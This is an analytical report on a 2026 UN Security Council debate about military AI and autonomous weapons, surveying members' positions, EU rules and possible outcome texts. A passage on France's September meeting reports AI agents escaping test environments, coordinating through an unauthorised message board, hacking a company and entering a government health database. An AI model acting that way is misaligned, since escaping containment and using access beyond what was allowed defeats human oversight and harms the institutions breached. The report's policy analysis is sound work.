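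This is a good argument against banning AI from warfare altogether, since a ban that Ukraine obeyed and Russia ignored would help the invader. It helps much less in deciding how an army may use a particular weapon. The laws of war impose the same duties on both sides, including the one defending itself. People in an ambulance are in equal danger whether a Ukrainian or a Russian drone mistakes it for an armoured vehicle.

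The war also shows why a country in Latvia's position might be wary of strict rules on human control. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so some drones carry software that takes over near the end of a flight. The pilot locks onto a vehicle on the screen, and the drone keeps following it if the picture disappears. A person has still chosen the target and the moment of attack, so the definition that experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026 would exclude this drone. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle. A rule that people must be able to stop a weapon at any time would be a problem for Ukraine even with this fairly modest use of software.

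In September 2024 a stray Russian attack drone carrying explosives crashed in the Rēzekne area of eastern Latvia. Nobody was hurt. More reliable navigation software might prevent some such accidents, but a stray drone could be more dangerous if its software searches for its own targets.

Braže was less specific about cyberattacks and disinformation, and didn't describe any particular Russian operation. She referred to a speech by Ukraine's minister at the same debate, then listed the manipulation of information, interference in democratic processes, and weaknesses in cybersecurity and biosecurity. She proposed safeguards for the information space, more critical thinking among the public and a better capacity to detect risks. She also wanted governments to support research and provide good data, and said that technology should enhance human potential rather than replace it.

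Braže asked states to agree on "guiding principles for the safe, legal, and ethical use of AI in military". She didn't mention a treaty, so her speech doesn't show whether Latvia would support a binding instrument.

She also wanted to prevent terrorists, criminals and aggressors from misusing military AI. States broadly agree about terrorists and criminals, but to apply a rule against aggressors, someone has to decide who they are. The Charter gives that responsibility to the Council, where Russia can veto any finding against itself.

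Braže promised that Latvia would bring AI before the Council as an urgent matter of peace and security, and Latvia did so by convening the November debate.

### The United Kingdom's preference for existing law

The most recent British statement found is from the Council's 29 October 2026 debate on maritime technology, so it only partly fills the gap. Chris Elmore, a junior foreign minister, warned that uncrewed weapons are becoming easier for states and armed groups to obtain and use against shipping, according to Newsroom America's *UK Sets Out Three Priorities for Emerging Technologies in Maritime Security* (2026). He called for rigorous testing and assurance, stronger cyber defences and infrastructure that can withstand attacks. Like Braže, he rejected any retreat from innovation.

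Armed groups have already done what he warned about. In June 2024 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, hit the cargo ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea with an uncrewed boat full of explosives, and the ship later sank. Rigorous testing would not have protected the crew, because the Houthis don't submit their weapons to safety checks. It could still prevent a navy from deploying an uncrewed boat that mistakes a fishing vessel for a warship.

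Elmore also noted that the International Maritime Organization had adopted the first global framework for remotely controlled and autonomous commercial ships that year. The organisation planned to start with a voluntary code, learn from its use and then make a version mandatory. A similar sequence could suit governments that want experience with autonomous weapons before they accept a treaty. However, shipping companies want common rules so that their vessels can enter foreign ports, and armies have no comparable reason to cooperate with their enemies.

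Britain's 2022 policy on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and rejects weapons without it. People can be involved by supervising the attack or by setting limits beforehand. The drone sent to hunt rocket launchers in a forest could therefore comply, even though nobody approves its choice of target. Britain's stated reason for this flexibility is that a ship may need to fire at a very fast missile before a sailor could react.

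That argument is persuasive for missile defence, but it doesn't show that a drone hunting vehicles needs the same autonomy. Waiting ten seconds for a person to check the drone's video might lose a commander an opportunity, but it would rarely lead to the loss of a ship. British policy leaves the armed forces to decide how much human involvement each case requires.

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the UK government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined. It has said it doesn't have fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them, but that promise is hard to test without a precise definition. Earlier in 2023 the UK had joined the United States in proposing the draft articles that would mostly apply existing law.

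The UK has been more enthusiastic about discussing technology in the Council. It convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. At a later meeting on scientific developments, Barbara Woodward, then the British ambassador, agreed in *The UK is committed to ensuring that technological progress serves as a force for peace* that the Council must stay ahead of emerging threats. She was particularly concerned about technologies that make one another more dangerous, such as AI and engineering biology. The UK therefore wants the Council to monitor new technology, but not necessarily to write weapons law.

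### France and Denmark's two categories

In a 2023 working paper for the Geneva talks, Denmark and France joined Bulgaria, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Norway in supporting a two-tier approach. They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. This goes further than the British position because it gives the second group its own rules. The approach leaves open whether the rules should be binding, since governments could put both tiers into a treaty or a political declaration.

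France had earlier favoured a political declaration, which it proposed with Germany in 2017. In 2019 its defence minister, Florence Parly, said France refused to leave decisions of life and death to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. The word "fully" is important because in 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, including those on attacking targets, beyond the limits people have set.

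The forest drone doesn't do that. It chooses which launcher to attack, but stays within the area, time and type of target that its commander set. Under the committee's definition it would be only partially autonomous, and France could use it under suitable conditions. Critics of China's ban object that few commanders would want the weapons it covers, and the same objection could therefore be made against the French ban. The second tier matters more, because it would govern weapons that armies are likely to buy.

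The French government plans to buy many of them. A 2023 military spending law set aside about €5 billion for drones up to 2030, and the defence ministry set up its own AI agency in 2024. These decisions give France an interest in keeping the prohibited category small. They don't contradict Parly's promise, since most military drones and AI programs are not fully autonomous in the French sense.

Denmark's interest is more recent. It closed several airports in September 2025 after unidentified drones appeared nearby, and it has paid Ukrainian manufacturers to make drones and other weapons for Ukraine's army. A defence against large numbers of drones may have to fire faster than people can approve each shot. Denmark could permit such a defence in the second tier, for example by limiting it to targets without people on board.

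In 2022, France and the UK joined the United States in promising to keep people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so both could have accepted Guterres's request on the subject.

### Greece's interest in the Council and the sea

Greece has taken a broad view of the Council's role. In September 2025 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis told the Council that it should rise to the task of governing AI as it once had with nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. The comparison gives the Council too much credit, but it suggests a more active role than Woodward's watchfulness. Greece followed up with the maritime debate and the informal expert group on technology.

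Greek companies control about a fifth of the world's merchant fleet by capacity, including the *Tutor* at the time, which helps to explain the choice of theme. In 2024 a Greek frigate in the Red Sea jammed Houthi drones with Centaur, a system developed in Greece. A treaty on lethal autonomous weapons probably wouldn't restrict Centaur, because it disrupts electronics and doesn't fire at anything. Greece could therefore support strict rules on lethal weapons without giving up this defence, though there is no evidence here that it supports such rules.

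### The European Union's rules at home

António Costa, the president of the European Council, apparently spoke for the EU at the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, he described the EU's AI Act as the first comprehensive set of rules for reliable AI and called for "the same ambition at international level". He also said that peace and security must remain human responsibilities.

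The AI Act is a poor model for weapons, because it excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells software to an army for sorting possible targets is exempt from the requirements it would face if it sold software for sorting job applications in Europe. The Act does show that governments can agree on binding duties, including testing systems and keeping records, for a technology that changes quickly.

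The regulation that set up the European Defence Fund in 2021 is less famous but more relevant. It bars funding for developing lethal autonomous weapons that strike humans unless people can meaningfully control which targets are chosen and whether to attack. Without such control, a swarm that hunted people carrying rifles would be ineligible. The forest drone is a harder case. It looks for vehicles, but rocket launchers have crews, so lawyers could disagree about whether its strikes are against humans.

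This rule is binding and uses the "meaningful" standard that many treaty supporters want. But it limits only what the fund pays for, so member states can still develop the same weapon with their own money or buy it abroad. The rule also exempts early warning systems and countermeasures, which matters now that the EU is planning a shared defence against drones.

A common EU statement would be made on behalf of Denmark, France, Greece and Latvia, but not the UK, which left the EU in 2020. EU foreign policy mostly requires unanimity, and the members include both treaty supporters and Poland, which joined the American draft articles. EU statements can therefore be firm on human control but vaguer about the legal form of any rules. Even if the EU's November text is found, it may not show what rules each of the bloc's four Security Council members would support.

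### Voluntary commitments and treaties without Russia

All five European members endorsed the 2023 American political declaration on responsible military AI. It asks states to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. France and the UK also backed the voluntary principles at the A Coruña summit. Voluntary commitments like these let the Europeans keep cooperating on responsible use while they disagree about a treaty.

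The European members can support rules without hypocrisy while running their own military programmes. The UK's 2025 defence review, for instance, promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. This system could operate under a strict treaty on autonomous weapons if people still choose the targets. The British government would face a harder choice if a treaty also limited AI that recommends targets, or set a minimum time for officers to check them.

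The Europeans may find it harder to agree on a treaty that Russia refuses to join. They differed on two earlier ones, the conventions banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Denmark, France and the UK joined both, while Greece joined only the landmine convention. Latvia never joined the cluster munitions convention, and its withdrawal from the landmine convention took effect in December 2025.

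Latvia might still accept a treaty on autonomous weapons if it allowed the drones that Latvia needs for its defence. Latvia also has a direct stake because, since February 2024, it and the UK have led an international coalition that supplies drones to Ukraine. A ban on weapons that nobody can control would barely affect the coalition's work. But a rule requiring an unbroken radio link to every drone could seriously hamper it, because Ukraine would not be allowed to attack with a drone while Russia was jamming its link.

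## What did the other members and states outside the Council say?

Searches found reports of statements by only two of the seven remaining elected members. Bahrain wanted to hold people to account for passing AI to armed groups, and Pakistan wanted to protect nuclear command systems from AI. India, which was not a Council member, called for human oversight of AI in armed conflict. None of the three reports mentions a position on an autonomous weapons treaty.

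Brief searches found no statements by Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Panama or Somalia. All five may have spoken, and their UN missions may have published the texts. For most of the seven, the best evidence on binding rules is older:

| Member | Speaker on 24 November | Earlier position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Jamal Fares Alrowaiei | A treaty on AI development (2024) |
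| Colombia | Unconfirmed | A protocol on autonomous weapons (2023) and a treaty on AI (June 2026) |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Liberia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Pakistan | Syed Haider Shah | A legal instrument on autonomous weapons (2023) |
| Panama | Unconfirmed | A protocol on autonomous weapons (2023 and 2026) |
| Somalia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

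### Bahrain and the attacks on its territory

Bahrain's ambassador, Jamal Fares Alrowaiei, told the Council that Iranian missiles and drones had targeted his country's industrial plants, energy facilities and digital infrastructure since 28 February 2026, according to *البحرين تحذر من تنامي استخدام الجماعات المسلحة* (2026) in the newspaper Akhbar Al Khaleej. The Council had held an emergency meeting on 2 July about Iranian attacks on Bahrain and Kuwait. Iran and the United States were still trading strikes over the Strait of Hormuz at the time, Global Issues reported. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet.

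Alrowaiei asked for protection for three "arteries" that connect the modern world: sea lanes, airspace and data flows. Data flows are the least familiar of the three as a military target. A drone that sets fire to a data centre could stop a hospital in another country from opening its patients' records, even if the fire kills nobody.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered the drones that hit Bahrain. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, normally flies to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so it doesn't select its own target. The newspaper doesn't say which models Iran used.

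The ambassador also warned that armed groups and terrorist organisations increasingly use AI to develop their military capabilities. He wanted to hold to account anyone who transfers the technology or its components to them in breach of Security Council resolutions. This needs no new treaty, because the Council has already imposed binding arms embargoes on several such groups, including the Houthis in Yemen. But the embargoes are hard to enforce, because an attack drone may contain a camera, a small engine and a processor that three companies sold legally to three different traders, none of whom knew what the buyer was building. UN investigators can trace some parts by their serial numbers, but usually only after someone has recovered the wreckage.

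Bahrain has supported a treaty on AI, though not necessarily one on weapons. Alrowaiei reminded the Council that Crown Prince Salman bin Hamad Al Khalifa had called in 2024 for an international treaty to regulate AI development, and said Bahrain supports an initiative by Finland and Norway on controlling advanced AI models. A treaty on AI development could require companies to test their most capable models and still leave armies free to use autonomous weapons, much as the EU's AI Act does.

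His proposals for diplomacy were more modest. He wanted states to watch for early signs of escalation, share their assessments of new risks, and use the results in mediation, peacekeeping and the protection of civilians. He thought the Council's new informal expert group on technology could help. He also said people should remain at the centre of decisions, but this is too general to show which decisions Bahrain thinks a commander must make in person.

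### Pakistan and nuclear command

Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, was mainly concerned about the arms race and the shrinking time for decisions in a crisis. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that he urged the Council to establish strict guardrails and regulatory frameworks. But it quotes him asking for something softer, "measures of restraint and confidence-building" in the military domain, which states can adopt without a treaty.

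Pakistan has reason to worry about having too little time to decide how to respond to a possible attack. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan a few minutes later. Pakistani officers had to judge whether it was the start of an attack, and they did not retaliate. Software that classified the missile as hostile and recommended an immediate response would have made restraint harder. Confidence-building measures have worked between the two countries. In May 2025, after four days of missile and drone strikes, the heads of their military operations spoke by telephone and agreed to stop firing.

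Like Guterres, Shah said that decisions on using nuclear weapons must remain under human control. He also wanted an absolute ban on using AI to target nuclear command, control and communications systems. Guterres had warned about states putting AI into their own command systems, whereas Pakistan was worried about an enemy using AI against such systems.

Suppose an army's software sorts through intercepted radio signals and identifies a convoy of trucks as a mobile nuclear command post, and the other side's leaders learn that their enemy can find such convoys. They may fear losing contact with their own forces in the first hour of a war, and decide to use their weapons early or let officers in the field launch them. The software could cause this even if nobody fired at the convoy.

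Such a ban would be hard to apply. Many armies use the same radios and satellites for nuclear and conventional forces, so an officer looking for a conventional headquarters may find a nuclear one by mistake. Inspectors could not easily check what an intelligence agency uses its software to find. The ban would also leave a state free to target the same systems without AI. A promise not to attack those systems by any means would be simpler to define, but military planners would probably resist it.

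An agreement India and Pakistan signed in 1988 is a partial precedent. Each promises not to attack the other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. They can do this because reactors are large and don't move. A list of secret command posts would help an attacker find them, so a similar agreement covering command posts would have to work without one.

Shah's last reported point was that states should take up all the issues in representative forums under the UN, with universal participation. The General Assembly fits that description better than the CCW, to which about a third of UN members don't belong. However, Russia and China also ask for inclusive forums and have been much less enthusiastic about treaty talks, so it is hard to tell from Shah's request which rules Pakistan wants. Pakistan was clearer in 2023, when it gave the CCW's expert group a paper proposing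 an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons.

### The five members whose statements are missing

Panama had taken the clearest position before the debate. It was one of the seven states that asked in 2026 for a draft protocol on autonomous weapons in 2027, and in 2023 it had proposed a full draft with Colombia, the Philippines and others. Foreign Minister Javier Martínez-Acha also said in September that new technology could help with early warning, protecting civilians and monitoring ceasefires, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller Martínez-Acha* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets would not affect an unarmed drone filming a ceasefire line.

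Colombia's president at the time, Gustavo Petro, proposed an international treaty on AI when he chaired a Council meeting on 10 June 2026. Radio Santa Fe's *Petro urgió al Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU regular la inteligencia* (2026) reports that he wanted public and democratic regulation, and wanted to stop a few private interests from controlling the technology. He warned that uncontrolled AI could lead to inequality, social manipulation and global conflict. The proposal was about AI in general, and Petro's term ended in August, so it is weak evidence of what Colombia wanted in November.

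Colombia has also faced armed groups with drones. In August 2025, a drone attack brought down a police helicopter during an operation against coca crops in Antioquia, killing at least 12 officers. The Colombian government could therefore want a treaty requiring other states to keep more autonomous drones away from such groups.

There is less evidence on the three African members. Drone attacks in Somalia killed 23 civilians, including 14 children, in 2024, according to *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (allAfrica, 2026), an analysis by Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa. The Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwanda of a drone attack on the airport in Goma in February 2024. These events give both governments reasons to care about the subject, but they don't show whether either wants a treaty.

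Nor do the positions of African groups settle the matter. The African Group in Geneva has called for binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons. In 2024 representatives of the Economic Community of West African States, to which Liberia belongs, supported negotiations on such rules in a communiqué adopted in Freetown. The African Union's Peace and Security Council has called for meaningful human control, and in 2025 it asked for a common African position on AI. But Hassen points out that governments don't always follow these commitments. In October 2026 Burundi and the Republic of the Congo abstained when the General Assembly's disarmament committee called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. (The Republic of the Congo is the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and was not on the Council.)

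### India and the other states outside the Council

Ambassador Harish Parvathaneni spoke for India. His main request, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026), was for human oversight of AI used in armed conflict. "Oversight" can mean less than "control". For example, an officer who watches video from ten armed drones and can recall any of them is overseeing the attack, even though software picks every target. But "oversight" may be the newspaper's word rather than the ambassador's, so it is weak evidence of India's position on control.

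Parvathaneni also said that AI tools, satellite imagery and digital platforms could help the UN anticipate and respond to crises. For example, software could compare this week's satellite pictures with last week's and alert an analyst to burnt villages. India has promoted the UN's use of technology before. In August 2021, when India held the Council's presidency, the Council called technology a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeeping.

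India has been wary of new talks on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on these weapons and argued that the CCW was the right forum. It was not among the five states that voted against the October 2026 resolution, so it supported it, abstained or did not vote.

General searches turned up no other national statement from outside the Council and no joint statement. They did not look for individual countries or groups by name, so there may well be many. Groups of states often speak together at open debates, which means that a country without a speech of its own may still have endorsed one. The table sorts the countries most likely to have said something distinct by their earlier positions:

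| Earlier position | States | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty now | Austria, Brazil, Mexico | Asked in 2026 for a draft protocol in 2027 |
| A treaty now | Philippines | Helped to put forward a draft protocol in 2023 |
| Voluntary norms first | Japan, South Korea | Endorsed the American political declaration of 2023 and proposed articles based on existing law |
| No negotiations | Israel | Voted against the October 2026 resolution |
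| Unclear | India, Switzerland, Ukraine | No recent statement found on the legal form of any rules |

A vote against a resolution is not quite the same as opposition to every new rule, so Israel's place in the table is tentative.

Ukraine's position is the hardest to classify. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the General Assembly in September 2025 that global rules on AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but he did not say whether the rules should be binding. His government has also encouraged companies to make drones more autonomous, and in 2023 its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, described fully autonomous killer drones as a logical and inevitable next step. Ukraine can consistently want common rules and build the weapons until those rules exist, but if Russia refused to join a treaty, Ukraine would have to choose between the treaty and the weapons.

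### Would rules favour advanced or weaker states?

Guterres told the Council that some states have had little say over new technologies. Some of these states could fear that rules would make matters worse, because the countries with the best technology would also write the definitions. Russia and China have each made similar complaints about Western dominance of AI. No report has been found of a speaker on 24 November applying this argument to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

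If a treaty exempted automatic guns that protect warships but banned cheap drones that search for vehicles, rich navies would keep their guns, while a country with a long border and no frigates would lose one of the few modern weapons it could afford. Testing rules could have a similar effect. If armies could use a weapon only after hundreds of realistic trials, large manufacturers could pay for the trials but small ones probably couldn't. Poorer countries would then have to buy approved weapons from the states that wrote the rules.

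The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual example of unequal rules. It recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states and barred every other member from having nuclear weapons. India refused to join, and its politicians later condemned the treaty as nuclear apartheid. Most countries without nuclear weapons still joined, partly because the treaty also stopped their neighbours from getting them, so even an unequal treaty can leave its weaker members safer than no treaty would.

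Hassen argues that a lack of rules hurts weaker states. Cluster munitions made by other countries have done lasting harm in Africa, which she sees as a warning about autonomous weapons. She also cites civilian deaths from drones, which killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan alone between January and October 2026, according to the UN Human Rights Office. A 2022 drone attack in Ethiopia's Tigray region killed at least 57 people.

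As Hassen acknowledges, these incidents do not establish that any weapon chose its own target. Attacking civilians is already illegal, so the deaths are better evidence for enforcing existing law, and for controlling who can buy drones, than for a treaty on autonomy. The link to autonomous weapons depends on how drones develop. An armed group or a poor army can now fly only as many drones at once as its trained pilots and working radio links allow. Software that finds targets by itself would remove much of that limit, and civilians in countries without good air defences would be the most exposed.

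Rules could also help governments that import their weapons. Hassen wants buyers to make suppliers disclose how a weapon selects targets and how it performed in tests. She also wants buyers to reassess the weapon after each software change. She warns that human supervisors offer little protection if they can't understand or influence what the system does. Suppliers may refuse to sell to a small defence ministry that asks for these disclosures on its own. If a treaty required every member to ask for them, a manufacturer that refused would lose many customers.

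Members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, but the United States, which never joined, sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Russia has used them there extensively. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise change what its members buy without stopping the largest manufacturers.

The fear of entrenchment is therefore a good reason for weaker states to help write the rules rather than go without them. Three African countries, Egypt, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, co-sponsored the October resolution. Weaker states can also veto an unfair text in the CCW, but that cannot produce the protections they want.

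## Did any outcome document follow?

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no outcome document from the debate: no resolution, presidential statement or press statement by the Security Council, no summary by Latvia, and no joint text by a group of states. One may still exist, because the searches didn't cover the UN's own press releases or news from December. The copy of UN News's live page on Global Issues was made while the meeting was still going on, so it doesn't show whether a document followed.

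A resolution is the least likely to have gone unnoticed. It would probably have been the Council's first on technology as a subject in its own right, and reporters would have had good reason to cover it. A three-paragraph press statement, or a letter in which Latvia summarised the speeches, could easily have attracted no coverage at all. (The UN numbers these documents in sequence, which makes them easy to check. Presidential statements carry the symbol S/PRST/2026 and a number, press statements appear among the press releases marked SC, and a summary would normally circulate as a letter with a number beginning S/2026.)

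An outcome document could still follow. Estonia held a debate on cybersecurity in June 2021 and only began sounding out members about a draft afterwards. Latvia's presidency ended on 30 November, so Liberia would now issue any presidential statement, but Latvia could still draft it.

### What each kind of document requires

| Document | Who must agree | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Nine members, with no permanent member voting against | Can bind all UN members |
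| Presidential statement | All 15 members | Official Council position, not normally binding |
| Press statement | All 15 members | Message to the media, not binding |
| Presidency's summary | The presiding government alone | One government's account of the meeting |
| Joint statement | The states that sign it | Political commitment by those states |

A permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it, but not by abstaining. In December 2021, 12 of the 15 members voted for a resolution on climate change and security, but Russia's vote against defeated it. Permanent members can't veto procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, so the Council can discuss AI over a permanent member's objections even when its members can't agree on anything to say about it.

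A resolution can contain both binding and non-binding provisions. If the Council "decides" that states shall keep targeting software away from armed groups, governments have to change their laws where necessary, but if it only "encourages" them to do so, they can ignore it without breaking the UN Charter.

Members don't vote on presidential statements. The president usually circulates a draft with a deadline, and the text is agreed if nobody objects in time. Any member can block it, whether elected, like Somalia, or permanent, like the United States. A presidential statement has less force than a resolution but can be harder to obtain, because a government that dislikes a resolution can abstain and let it pass, while it must either accept a presidential statement or block it.

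A press statement needs the same agreement, though governments may care less about its wording because it isn't a formal Council document. Members often issue one within hours of a terrorist attack to condemn it, and it would be a less natural outcome of a debate on technology.

### Which texts were within reach

News reports give the positions of only four Council members at the debate: Bahrain, China, Pakistan and Russia. Any judgment about what all 15 could have accepted must therefore rely heavily on the earlier records of the other 11.

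A resolution demanding negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty almost certainly could not have passed, because Russia and the United States hold vetoes. A presidential statement with the same demand would have needed both countries' active consent.

A general presidential statement was more realistic. It could have said that new technology brings both benefits and dangers, that existing international law applies to its use in war, and that peacekeepers should have better equipment. Nebenzia's list of what supports international security, which included the Charter and the laws of war, could have gone into such a text almost unchanged. The United States also argues from existing law. But it would probably have resisted any mention of independent oversight, as well as China's wish to make the UN the main forum for governing technology.

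Latvia's best option might have been a text on armed groups. Bahrain raised the subject at the debate, and no government openly supports giving terrorists better drones. According to Security Council Report, the Council has dealt with technology most consistently in its counter-terrorism work, where it has adopted a substantial body of resolutions. Even so, technology was one of the issues that made the talks on September's terrorism statement tense.

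It is harder to judge whether members could have agreed on human control over nuclear weapons. Pakistan called for it at the debate, and China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had all endorsed it between 2022 and 2024. But the American commitments came from the Biden administration, and no Russian position has been found. All five permanent members might have accepted a single sentence on it, but one refusal would have removed that sentence.

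Latvia did not need anyone's permission to publish a summary. If many speakers favoured a treaty, Latvia could have said so in the summary, and governments that disagreed could have objected but not blocked it. A joint statement was also possible, because there was a recent precedent.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of its Council term, Slovenia issued a statement on AI and international security with Denmark, France and Greece. According to *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the four countries committed to keep following what AI means for the Council's work. They said states must follow international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, when using AI, but took no direct position on how to govern AI. The analysis attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have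 any role in governing AI.

The four issued that statement more than three months after Korea's debate on AI. Denmark and Greece leave the Council on 31 December 2026, so they may have a similar reason to publish something at the end of the year.

### What earlier meetings produced

The Council has usually discussed technology without agreeing on a text. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings devoted to technology from late 2016 to March 2026. Nearly two-thirds were Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings that any member can organise and that produce no Council decision. In the same period the Council adopted only one text devoted to technology.

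These were the main formal meetings:

| Date | Convened by | Subject | Text that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Estonia | Cybersecurity | None; Estonia dropped its draft |
| August 2021 | India | Technology in peacekeeping | Presidential statement |
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | AI | No Council text |
| June 2024 | South Korea | Cyber threats | No Council text |
| October 2024 | Switzerland | Scientific developments | Presidential statement |
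| December 2024 | United States | AI | No Council text |
| September 2025 | South Korea | AI | No Council text, but the joint statement by four members |
| September 2026 | France | The most advanced AI models | None found |
| October 2026 | Greece | Technology and maritime security | None found |

The 2021 "force multiplier" statement was about the Council's own peacekeepers, which is presumably why Security Council Report doesn't count it as a text on technology itself. It was also easier to agree on. A peacekeeping mission can fly a camera drone to look for ambushes without new rules on what armies may do, although the host government may worry about who sees the pictures.

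Switzerland's statement of 21 October 2024 was broader. According to Security Council Report's summary, the Council said that scientific developments must be consistent with international law and that different technologies may accelerate one another, with both promise and risk. For example, an AI model that helps to design proteins can speed up work on a vaccine or on a toxin. The Council also called for cooperation to narrow the technological gap between countries, and committed itself to taking scientific advances into account more systematically. Russia accepted that commitment even though it has repeatedly questioned whether the Council should discuss AI as a general theme.

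Estonia's failed draft of 2021 is the more useful comparison for Latvia, since both are small Baltic states that used a presidency to hold a high-level open debate. The draft expressed concern about the malicious use of digital technology, called for responsible behaviour by states and noted that existing legal obligations apply online. Members broadly supported its aims but disagreed over the wording on international law, and some feared that a Council text would interfere with talks in the General Assembly. A Latvian text on military AI could have faced both objections, with the second applying to the talks in Geneva instead.

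The three AI meetings between 2023 and 2025 also produced no Council text. At Korea's debate, which President Lee Jae Myung chaired, members disagreed over whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules, according to *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

A debate without an outcome document imposes no duties on anyone, but it can still improve understanding of a subject. In the 2021 cybersecurity debate, speakers mostly repeated positions they had already taken in the General Assembly. At South Korea's 2024 debate on the same subject, they discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals and what cyber threats meant for sanctions and peacekeeping.

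### The September meeting with the AI companies

France's meeting on 23 September 2026 was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The French foreign minister chaired it. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, addressed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's best-known prize, also spoke. He warned of AI operating independently of human control, a danger he said "none can contain alone", according to The News International.

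The debate took place shortly after the UN's Scientific Panel on AI described how a group of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. On the day of the debate, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. This is a reasonable case for discussing AI there, but it doesn't show what the Council should do about a private company's faulty test, which national regulators could investigate much faster. The United States and China also took opposing positions on global governance, so a substantial agreed text was unlikely.

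Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, supported France on the Council's role. He said that technology affecting warfare, sovereignty and stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", and that members should prepare common defences before a collapse. He warned against both too much and too little regulation, particularly where AI is connected to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but his remarks don't show whether Liberia wants a treaty. Liberia took over the presidency from Latvia on 1 December, so the Council's new president agrees that it should deal with the subject.

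### The informal expert group

The new Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which Greece and Latvia set up, held its first meeting on 18 November, before the debate. This was the most concrete step Council members took on technology that month. The other participating members, the scope of the group's terms of reference and the date of its next meeting are unconfirmed.

In March 2026, Security Council Report proposed a group with the same name. It pointed out that the Council has no permanent agenda item on these technologies and receives no regular reports about them, so its attention to them depends on which country holds the presidency. An expert group could follow the subject from one presidency to the next and bring it into the Council's existing work on particular conflicts. Greece and Latvia may have adopted a different plan, so the proposal is only a rough guide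 to what their group will do.

A group on climate and security, set up by Germany and other members in 2020, gives some idea of how this could work. It has looked at how climate change affects countries on the Council's agenda, such as Somalia, and it continued to meet after Russia's veto in December 2021. Such a group consists of diplomats from the members' UN missions, who can question UN officials and outside specialists without first agreeing on a text.

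The technology group could begin with places where the Council already has peacekeepers, such as Abyei, which both Sudan and South Sudan claim. Pakistani peacekeepers there have patrolled near the site of a drone attack. The experts could ask whether the mission can detect small drones, how much warning its patrols get and who analyses the wreckage. If the answers revealed weaknesses, members could propose a paragraph on drone detection the next time the Council renewed the mission's mandate. The Council might agree to this more easily than to a general statement on AI, because governments would be deciding about equipment for one mission.

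However, the group cannot change a mandate. That takes a resolution, so Russia or the United States could still refuse any wording the experts suggested. If sceptical members stayed away from the group, its organisers might not learn of their objections until the formal negotiations.

Greece leaves the Council six weeks after the first meeting, so Latvia will need other members to keep the group going.
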